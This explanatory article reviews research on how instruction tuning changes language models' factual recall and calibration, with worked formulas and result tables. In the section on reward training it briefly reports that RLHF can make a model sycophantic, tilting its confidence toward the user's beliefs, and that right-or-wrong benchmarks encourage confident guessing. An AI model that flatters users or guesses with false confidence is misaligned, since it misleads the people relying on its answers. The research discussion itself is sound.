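The chat system was a strong baseline. Its prompts included six worked examples and varied hints on how to approach each question. It checked every candidate answer with a yes-or-no question, and a small regression fitted on training data turned the signals into probabilities. The paper's appendix describes repeated sampling for this system, but the limitations section mentions a single generation per question, so it is unclear whether both systems were sampled a similar number of times.

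Because these two systems differ in more than their weights, Khalil and Mourad also ran the completion system on both versions of all four families, refitting the thresholds where needed. Changing only the weights lowered the score by 0.085 for each of the two Gemma 3 models, 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and 0.000 for Gemma 2 27B, which showed no loss across the whole task. For Gemma 3 27B, the weights account for roughly three quarters of the 0.116 gap, and the remaining 0.03 comes from other differences between the two systems.

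### Did the tuned models forget?

Khalil and Mourad infer from the tuned Gemma 3 27B's lower ceiling that it "forgot facts it learned". Later they say only that facts the base model can recover become extremely rare in the tuned model's output. Their evidence supports this later claim much better than the claim of forgetting.

An answer can be missing from a small sample and still have a fair probability. If the model gives it with probability $p$ on each draw, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ draws is

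$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model gives an answer with probability $p = 0.05$ per sample, that answer has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples and a 96% chance in 64. A ceiling estimated from about ten samples therefore misses many answers that the model still produces occasionally.

The ceiling can also fall because the model has become more certain. In the earlier temperature example, sharpening changed the probabilities of three candidates from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the third candidate is correct, its chance of appearing at least once in ten samples drops from 65% to about 20%. The order of the candidates hasn't changed, so it would be odd to call this forgetting.

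Sharpening can't explain everything, because it leaves the most likely answer in place. Under completion prompts, the share of questions whose most frequent answer was right fell from 0.88 to 0.58, so tuning must have reordered the answers to many questions. But a correct answer that drops from most likely to second most likely is still in the model. The tuned Gemma 3 27B had a voted accuracy of 0.59 through chat and a ceiling of 0.69, so the right answer appeared among its samples for about 10 of the 41 questions it got wrong.

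The study's design also tends to favour the base model. Khalil and Mourad built the prompts and sampling procedure around completion, then applied them to the tuned weights. They chose each model's best wording on the same 100 questions they scored, which inflates the probe results, and they acknowledge that this helps a model more when its wordings differ widely. The paper also describes the ceiling inconsistently, labelling the tuned figure as a chat result in the table but presenting it in the text as a result for the matched completion prompt. The study covers only four pairs, two of which show a small tax or none, so we can't use it to determine how common the effect is.

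We could test for erasure by giving both versions of Gemma 3 the encoding tasks from WikiProfile. If the tuned model could no longer complete the sentence about a lake even with the original passage in its prompt, and thinking didn't help, we would have much stronger evidence that tuning had erased the fact.

Instruction tuning could plausibly make a model lose knowledge, because supervised fine-tuning can damage stored facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a controlled test that trains a model on a mixture of facts it already knows well and facts it doesn't know, and measures its accuracy on other well-known facts kept out of training. Learning the new facts lowers this accuracy, so the paper treats the resulting hallucinations as a form of forgetting. Ordinary instruction data could have the same effect if its example answers contain facts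 that the base model never learned. Whether this happened to Gemma 3 is unknown.

### An earlier test without questions

*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar drop in the previous generation of open models. Its method was designed to measure factual knowledge without depending on how well a model understands a question. The prompt contains only a list of 50 pairs that share a relation, followed by the name being tested, as in "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The method then compares the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of 99 alternatives from the same relation, so there is no output to parse, and random guessing would score 1%.

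The study tested 49 models on 20,000 facts covering 50 relations. The tuned model scored lower than its base model in 12 of 13 pairs, five of which are shown in the table.

| Base model | Base accuracy | Tuned version | Tuned accuracy | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.846 | Llama 2 Chat | 0.739 | 0.811 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.793 | Mistral Instruct | 0.639 | 0.793 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.793 | OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.750 | 0.869 |
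| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.832 | Nous Hermes 2 SFT | 0.835 | 0.928 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.749 | Gemma 7B Instruct | 0.511 | 0.557 |

Mistral 7B lost 15 points when tuned one way and 4 when tuned another, so the size of the loss depends on the tuning run. Khalil and Mourad reached the same conclusion from the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

Wu and colleagues read the last column as the share of the tuned model's facts that the base model already knew, and conclude that most of the tuned models' knowledge comes from the base models. The Gemma figure is hard to reconcile with that reading of the column. Gemma's base model gets 75% of all facts right, so we would expect it to get at least 75% right among the facts its tuned version knows, but the reported value is 56%.

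The numbers make more sense as the share of the base model's facts that survive tuning. On that reading, about 82% of the tuned Gemma's facts were already in the base model (0.557 × 0.749 / 0.511), as were about 93% of the tuned Llama 2 70B's. These values are rough because the published figures are averages over relations. The original conclusion still holds and is stronger than the published numbers suggest.

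The method has the same weakness as the instruction tax study. Tuned models may do worse on a bare list of names and dates because it looks nothing like the conversations they were recently trained on. Wu and colleagues also point out that completing such a list shows a different kind of knowledge from answering a question. A model that continues "France Paris Spain Madrid Germany" with "Berlin" may not connect that relation with the word "capital".

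### Looking inside the network

Both studies infer knowledge from models' outputs. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead compares activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer. It examines Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at three stages: as base models, after supervised fine-tuning only, and after full tuning.

Their first method, causal tracing, finds where a network draws on a fact. It uses pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", each followed by a prompt to judge the statement true or false. The researchers run the true statement and save the activations. They then run the false statement, replacing the activation at one layer and token position with its counterpart from the true run. If the output moves from FALSE towards TRUE, that activation carries relevant information.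 Repeating this for every layer and token position produces a map of these locations.

The maps for the base and fully tuned Llama were almost the same, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. When Du and colleagues copied activations between the two versions, base activations almost always worked in the tuned model, but tuned activations often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones.

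The second method is a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and predicts whether a statement is true. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the activations for true statements and subtract the average for false ones. The result is a direction $\mathbf{t}$. For a new statement with activation $\mathbf{h}$, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{t})$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They trained each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth.

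Probes trained on the base model classified the tuned model's activations about as accurately as probes trained on the tuned model itself. On statements about which country a city is in, the tuned Mistral's own probe was 95.9% accurate and the base model's probe was 95.8% accurate. Across six datasets and both model families, using the base model's probe on the fully tuned model lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points and often raised it slightly. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's activations also flipped the tuned model's TRUE and FALSE answers about as well as adding its own direction did.

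Directions don't always transfer this well. Du and colleagues ran a similar test on the direction that makes a model refuse requests. Adding the tuned Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

The truth probe is a rare case of a tool fitted on a base model that works on the chat version without refitting. But Du and colleagues measured only its accuracy, so the values of $p$ could be badly calibrated on the tuned model even if nearly all of them fall on the right side of 0.5.

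The statements were also simple and mostly about well-known facts, and judging a statement is easier than producing the answer. One tuned model, the supervised version of Mistral, scored at chance on the truth datasets, so the probe experiment did not include it. The results make a wholesale loss of knowledge unlikely in these models, but they can't show whether tuning preserved a particular obscure fact, such as the area of a little-known lake.

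Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons as a possible cause of the changes in confidence. These neurons scale the scores of all tokens up or down with little effect on their order, much as the sampling temperature does. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar strengths, so these neurons don't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. They did not identify the cause.

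### Why recall can fall while multiple-choice accuracy rises

Tuning often raises accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU, which seems to contradict the instruction tax. But an open question is harder, because the correct answer has to compete with everything the model might say and not just with a few alternatives. Here are invented probabilities for one obscure fact before and after tuning:

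| Answer | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| A common wrong figure | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Wrong option B | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wrong option C | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Wrong option D | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the question is open-ended, the base model is more likely to give the correct figure than any other answer in the table, while the tuned model is most likely to give the common wrong one. A multiple-choice test that offers only the correct figure and options B to D leaves out that wrong answer, so both models should choose correctly, and the scores would not show that the tuned model does worse on the open-ended question.

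Calderon and colleagues observed this difference between recognising and recalling an answer. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and nine models did better on the reversed ones.

Meanwhile, tuning raises scores for reasons that have little to do with recall. On Pinocchio, part of the tuned models' lead came from giving the right kind of output. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of knowledge about statistical distributions, tuned models matched or beat their base versions in every family. On several tasks, tuning raised the score from zero, probably because the base model had failed to answer properly rather than because it knew nothing. Scores fell on a few tasks, including some for Gemma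 3, the family with the largest instruction tax.

An average can rise while a model loses many individual answers. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count separately the questions that go from right to wrong and those that go from wrong to right. Some of these changes are luck, since a model that guesses correctly once may guess wrongly the next time. With $k$ options and accuracies $a$ before and $a'$ after tuning, they estimate the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance as

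$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

The formula multiplies the estimated share of lucky guesses before tuning by the error rate after tuning. Suppose a base model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and its tuned version answers 66, with 10 correct answers lost and 16 gained. By this formula, chance explains about 4.5 of the losses, leaving about 5.5 that need another explanation. The correction assumes that guesses before and after tuning are independent. But two versions of the same network may well make the same guesses, in which case the correction subtracts too many losses.

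Harmon and colleagues applied this to the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using worked examples to teach the base models the answer format. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses overall, which were largest on questions about culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models lost less. The researchers caution that a lost answer may still be in the weights, and that many gains probably come from better access to existing knowledge.

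The choice of facts to test matters as much as the question format. In Khalil and Mourad's results, tuning hardly affected recall of neighbouring countries but greatly reduced recall of areas and seating capacities. A benchmark of widely known facts would have missed most of this loss. To measure how a tuning run changed recall, a team would have to compare the model's answers before and after tuning, question by question, using open questions about facts as obscure as the ones its users ask for.

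## Why are base models calibrated, and why can tuning undo it?

A model can lose facts and stay calibrated. If tuning makes it less accurate on obscure lakes and its confidence falls by the same amount, users can still judge from its confidence how far to trust its answers. In most tests, however, tuned models are overconfident. Du and colleagues did not find the cause inside the network, but the training objectives offer an explanation. These objectives also explain why base models are calibrated even though nobody trains them to judge how sure they are.

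### How predicting text produces calibrated answers

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss. For each piece of training text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that text, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%. The first answer is right 60% of the time, and the second is right the rest of the time. The average loss is

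$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

Changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% reduces the loss to about 0.673, and no other split gives a lower loss. A miscalibrated model therefore has a higher loss than necessary, and training tends to remove the excess.

The argument is simple when every answer is a single letter. In free text, the model spreads its probability over many wordings, and the loss has no term for their meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains how calibration can arise in free text too.

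They begin by grouping answers by meaning. A function $B$ assigns each answer text $z$ to a question $x$ to a class. The probability of a class $k$ is the total probability of its texts:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Semantic confidence is the probability of the largest class, which researchers estimate from samples. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest class is correct.

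We can change the model in a simple way. For each confidence level $c$, we choose a number $\tau$ between −1 and 1, multiply the probability of every text in the top class by $e^{\tau}$, and rescale all probabilities to add up to one. For example, multiplying by about 0.64 before rescaling lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.6. The wordings within each class keep their relative probabilities.

If the top class is correct for a fraction $a$ of the questions with confidence $c$, this reweighting changes the average loss by

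$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this curve is $c - a$, the confidence minus the accuracy. A small reweighting in the right direction lowers the loss if the two differ. If they are equal, the curve has its only minimum at zero, so no reweighting lowers the loss. In the example, the reweighting lowers the loss by 0.023, which matches the earlier calculation even though the answers are now free text.

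Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated on its top class exactly when no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove that a model close to meeting one condition is close to meeting the other.

### What the proof leaves open

The equivalence doesn't establish whether real base models can still be improved by reweighting. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused, which is weaker than assuming that it finds the best possible model. They cite a related theorem by Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, if a small network can represent a set of adjustments, then none of them would improve the best network of a slightly larger size. But real training doesn't necessarily find the best network of a given size.

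The argument also requires the reweighting to be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting the probability of an answer before it has written that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the reweighting multiplies the probability of each candidate token, before rescaling, by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

where $g$ is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class if the model writes that token next.

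Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30%, and we want to lower Canberra to 60%. If the first word is "Canberra", then $g = 1$, and the word's probability falls by a seventh after rescaling. If it is "Sydney", then $g = 0$, and its probability rises by a third. A neutral opening such as "It's" leaves both cities as likely as before, so $g = 0.7$ and the opening's probability doesn't change. In that case, the correction happens when the model names the city.

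The model can make this correction only if it can estimate how likely it is to end up answering Canberra. It doesn't need information about whether Canberra is correct. The proof shows that a small circuit with access to $g$ could do the reweighting, but not that training would produce one.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The top class is calibrated exactly when no reweighting by confidence lowers the loss | Proved |
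| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a related theorem in support |
| The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict the class of its own answer | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit can represent it |

Even if the argument holds, it covers only the probability of the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all classes at once would involve a much larger family of reweightings, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider too large to learn. The theory therefore provides no reason to trust, for example, the 20% a base model might give its second choice.

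The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. A base model is trained to predict documents, so where many documents repeat a mistake, the model could be well calibrated about what people write but overconfident about what is true.

Calibration doesn't imply a low error rate either. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a lower limit on a base model's error rate, which falls as the model becomes less calibrated. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

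### What reward training optimises instead

Preference or reward training replaces the cross-entropy loss, and with it the reason to expect calibration. Take another group of questions on which the model's first answer is right 60% of the time and its second answer is right the other 40%. Suppose that nothing the model has learned tells it which questions are which. A calibrated model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a right answer now earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model that gives its first answer with probability $q$ has an expected reward of

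$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$. Always giving the first answer is the best policy, although it is wrong 40% of the time.

Developers usually limit such changes by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. With original probabilities $p_0$, reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

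The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities $p$ are from the old ones, $p_0$. The best $p$ is $p^*(y) = p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is because the objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, and only the second term depends on $p$. That term is largest when $p = p^*$.

In our example, the two answers have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the new confidence is

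$$\frac{0.6\,e^{6}}{0.6\,e^{6} + 0.4\,e^{4}} \approx 0.92$$

The first answer is still right only 60% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated model has become overconfident by 32 percentage points. The training still did what it was meant to do, raising the chance that a single sampled answer is correct from 52% to 58%. With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 1$, confidence would rise only to 0.65, and with a weaker one of $\beta = 0.05$ it would reach 0.99. If both answers earned the same expected reward, confidence would stay at 0.6.

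This is a simplified model. Real training also improves accuracy wherever the network can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it rarely reaches the exact optimum. But the same mechanism applies to DPO, which is derived from this penalised objective.

Tuning can also reward something other than the truth. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that RLHF can make a model more sycophantic, so that its confidence follows the user's beliefs. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to the right answer to a question and 40% to a wrong one, but the reward model scores the wrong answer 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, tuning lowers the probability of the right answer to 36%. Small errors in a reward model could therefore produce some of the reordering in Khalil and Mourad's results.

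Kalai and colleagues make a related argument about benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. If the benchmark deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average. They conclude that optimising models for right-or-wrong benchmarks encourages confident guessing, and propose changing how existing benchmarks score abstentions.

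This explains why a model would answer a question it should decline. It doesn't fully explain overconfidence, since a model could answer every question and still spread its samples over several answers in the right proportions. The model becomes overconfident by concentrating its samples on the most rewarded answer, as in the calculation above.

### Testing the predictions

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, but doesn't rule it out. They tested the theory in over 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

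The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA and SimpleQA for facts, GSM8K for school mathematics, and OpenMathInstruct-2 for mostly competition-level mathematics. Every prompt contained five worked examples. The researchers drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, and for the factual questions another language model grouped the answers by meaning. They measured a smoothed version of ECE.

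Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or in a full sentence. For full-sentence answers, the examples deliberately varied the phrasing, so the models had to be calibrated across many wordings. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies using multiple-choice tests, by contrast, found that larger base models were better calibrated.

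Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. To find out which stage was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning, and one after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO doesn't.

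The supervised and DPO versions are easier to compare with each other than with the base model, because both received their examples in a chat template while the base model received plain text. The template is unlikely to be the main problem, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute most of the calibration loss in their own comparison to the weights. But we can't infer from three versions of one model how other families respond to the same training stages.

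The worked examples also make these results less applicable to chat users, who rarely put five solved questions before their own.

### Why step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration

Step-by-step reasoning made even base models underconfident on both mathematics datasets, although they were well calibrated when they answered immediately. The questions were the same, so difficulty alone can't explain the change.

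The theory predicts this because a model can't reweight its final answer from the first token if it can't yet predict that answer. Reasoning is useful because it reaches answers that the model couldn't have produced immediately.

Reasoning can make a model underconfident because semantic confidence measures agreement among samples. Suppose 30 of 50 reasoning attempts reach the correct result and the other 20 make scattered mistakes. The confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is correct. If this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays around 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K. Tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident there but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, so always raising the confidence would not correct for reasoning.

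They tested reasoning only on mathematics. Results may differ for factual questions, because a model that reasons briefly about a well-known capital can probably predict its answer from the start. Prediction should be harder for the obscure facts that Calderon and colleagues' models recalled only with thinking. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, also treats it as an open question whether semantic calibration survives reasoning with many dependent steps.

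### Predicting calibration without an answer key

The theory suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, researchers can train it to predict them and measure how well it does.

Nakkiran and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question, reduced each to its final result, and trained the extra weights to produce that result directly from the question, skipping any reasoning the model would normally do first. They then measured the gap between the predicted distribution of answers and the model's actual one on 2,000 held-out questions.

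The test was repeated on five Qwen 2.5 base models with three styles of answer. Models with a small gap were also well calibrated. The gaps and calibration errors were largest with step-by-step reasoning, and in the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the 15 results come from one family and one dataset. The probe is also unsuitable for checking a chat model after reward training. In the earlier example, training raised the confidence from 0.6 to 0.92, which would make the model's answers easier to predict but worsen its calibration. Passing the probe indicates good calibration only if the model has also minimised cross-entropy on similar questions.

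### The conflict over supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so under the theory it should preserve calibration on data like the fine-tuning data. But two studies of label smoothing found that supervised fine-tuning causes overconfidence.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families on Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, and found that calibration on MMLU got worse. These runs included only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't have caused the decline.

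The authors' remedy changes the training target. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the actual next token towards 1. Label smoothing takes a small share $\varepsilon$ of that target and spreads it evenly over all $K$ tokens in the vocabulary, so the target for token $k$ becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[k \text{ is the actual token}] + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a hypothetical vocabulary of four tokens, the actual token gets a target of 0.925 and each of the others gets 0.025, so the model no longer gains from pushing any probability to 1. Smoothing reduced the calibration error with little effect on accuracy, but it helped much less in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 than in the 8-billion version. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models' combination of large vocabularies and small internal representations, which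 already limits how concentrated their predictions can be.

A follow-up, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on two multilingual versions of MMLU. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten options. The ECE values, averaged over languages, were:

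| Model and benchmark | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
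| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

OpenHermes and Tulu 3 are the instruction datasets. Tuning raised the error in every row except Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, where it fell slightly. The effect depends heavily on the model and the data. OpenHermes increased Gemma's error on GlobalMMLU sixfold but barely changed Mistral's. Smoothing lowered the tuned model's error in all twelve comparisons.

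The effect also reached languages that the instruction data didn't contain. On questions in Yoruba, tuning raised confidence without changing accuracy.

### Can data and measurement explain the conflict?

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of model. Nakkiran and colleagues isolated the effect of supervised fine-tuning only in Mistral 7B, which was also the model least damaged in the multilingual study. They might have found much more damage in Gemma 2 2B.

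The label-smoothing studies suggest that the data is responsible. MMLU questions differ from typical instruction data, and the theory predicts calibration only on familiar data. Huang and colleagues support this with a bound on the calibration error for unfamiliar inputs. The bound grows when the network's internal features become less diverse, which other studies report as an effect of fine-tuning. But it is an upper bound, so a higher value allows a larger error without showing that one will occur. Unfamiliar data also can't be the whole explanation, because trivia and mathematics benchmarks differ from most instruction data too, yet the supervised version of Mistral remained better calibrated on them than the DPO version.

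The studies also measure different kinds of confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues use agreement among sampled answers. The multilingual study computes each option's perplexity, which measures how unlikely its tokens are on average, and rescales the results to add up to one. These rescaled scores can be miscalibrated even if the model minimises cross-entropy.

This measure may also make the base models look better than they are. Their accuracy on GlobalMMLU ranged from 33% to 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. Their option probabilities had reported entropies of 1.59 to 1.86. If these are in bits, as their size implies, the maximum is 2, which occurs when all four options are equally probable. The base models were often close to guessing with near-equal probabilities, so their low ECE is as uninformative as that of a small model that can't use option letters.

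*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, question answering and mathematics and tracked 12 confidence measures. It uses "calibration" to mean how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. By that definition, calibration worsened after tuning in 112 of 216 combinations and improved in 104. This seems to be direct evidence that the measure of confidence matters, but the results are hard to interpret because they don't measure ECE.

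The even split may also be partly an artefact. For one model, BART, the results for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal and opposite (+0.209 and −0.208 on translation, −0.467 and +0.467 on mathematics). We would expect this if the analysis treated high entropy as high confidence, when it means low confidence. In that case, some of the apparent losses would be gains, and some of the apparent gains would be losses.

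In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found overconfidence on test questions from the same dataset used for training. They sorted training questions from OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them, then tuned the model on six mixtures of the same size, ranging from only unknown questions to only known ones. The more known questions a mixture contained, the worse the calibration became. Neither unfamiliar data nor the measure of confidence can easily explain these results.

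When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising, eventually averaging over 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it trained on unknown questions, confidence and accuracy rose together. Training on known questions also left confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 after 600 steps, compared with 0.85 for unknown questions.

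These results are compatible with the equivalence theorem, which applies to the loss on new questions rather than on the training examples. If a model is overconfident on test questions, a reweighting would lower its test loss, so training has not minimized that loss. The training loss can keep falling as the model's confidence on the training examples approaches 1, long after it has stopped learning anything useful. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same explanation for overconfident image classifiers, whose developers often continue training after the test loss has started to rise. Developers of language models usually stop pretraining before that happens, but someone who fine-tunes for accuracy on a small dataset may not.

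The success of label smoothing fits this account. Smoothing the targets of a model at its lowest possible loss would make it underconfident. Smoothing improved calibration in the tuned models, so they were probably past the point of lowest loss on MMLU.

Wang and colleagues started from models that were already instruction-tuned, so their experiment doesn't measure what the first round of tuning does to a base model. The differences between mixtures are still informative, because training on each mixture started from the same weights. They found that known facts encourage overconfidence, which makes choosing instruction data difficult, because unknown facts can damage the recall of other facts, as the controlled test of fine-tuning in the previous section showed. Deleting known examples wasn't a reliable fix, since removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened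 it on OpenBookQA.

Wang and colleagues had more success when they kept the known examples and penalized overconfidence only on those. Their method treats an example as known if its loss during training is below a regularly updated threshold. With label smoothing as the penalty, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.112 to 0.025, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the penalty to every example lowered accuracy, because the model's confidence on new material has to rise as it learns.

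## How much calibration is lost between a base model and its chat version?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with size, but replacing an option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. The RLHF versions looked badly calibrated at first, but a sampling temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on several evaluations. This correction is large enough to turn probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% on a four-option question into about 68%, 11%, 11% and 11%.

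A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) documented the same kind of loss in GPT-4, whose calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after post-training. But post-training also helped on TruthfulQA, where the base version was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 and the version trained with RLHF was far ahead, according to *GPT-4*, OpenAI's web page introducing the model.

GPT-4 was also well calibrated on medical licensing questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that 93% of the answers GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. But this compares two generations of models, so it doesn't measure how tuning affected either.

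Developers seem to have stopped publishing calibration comparisons between base models and their chat versions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the GPT-4 report an exception and say later releases did not follow its example. Their review included the reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it was meant as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. For newer models, the evidence on how tuning affects calibration comes from open-weight models.

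### The effect of the weights and the effect of the template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on six pairs of base and tuned models. They gave MMLU questions to each base model, to its tuned version with the same plain prompt, and to the tuned version inside its chat template. Confidence was the probability of the answer letter. The first three columns of numbers are ECE values:

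| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Error rate with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

On average, tuning added 13.1 percentage points of ECE and the template another 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and 1.1 with the template, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy. The base models answered between 49% and 81% of the questions correctly, which makes their low calibration errors more meaningful than those in the multilingual tests, where the base models were often close to guessing.

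If a model is always completely certain of its answer, its ECE equals its error rate, which is shown in the last column. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the 27B version comes close, so both gave nearly 100% probability to whichever answer they chose. The ECE of Llama 3.1 70B is only about half its error rate.

This interpretation assumes that the ECE covers only the chosen answer. The study describes counting the confidence in all four options, but its numbers don't fit that description. If all four were counted, a model that is always certain would have an ECE of half its error rate, or 0.21 for Gemma 3 4B. That model's reported Brier score of 0.416 is also above the maximum of about 0.35 that four options could produce at its accuracy.

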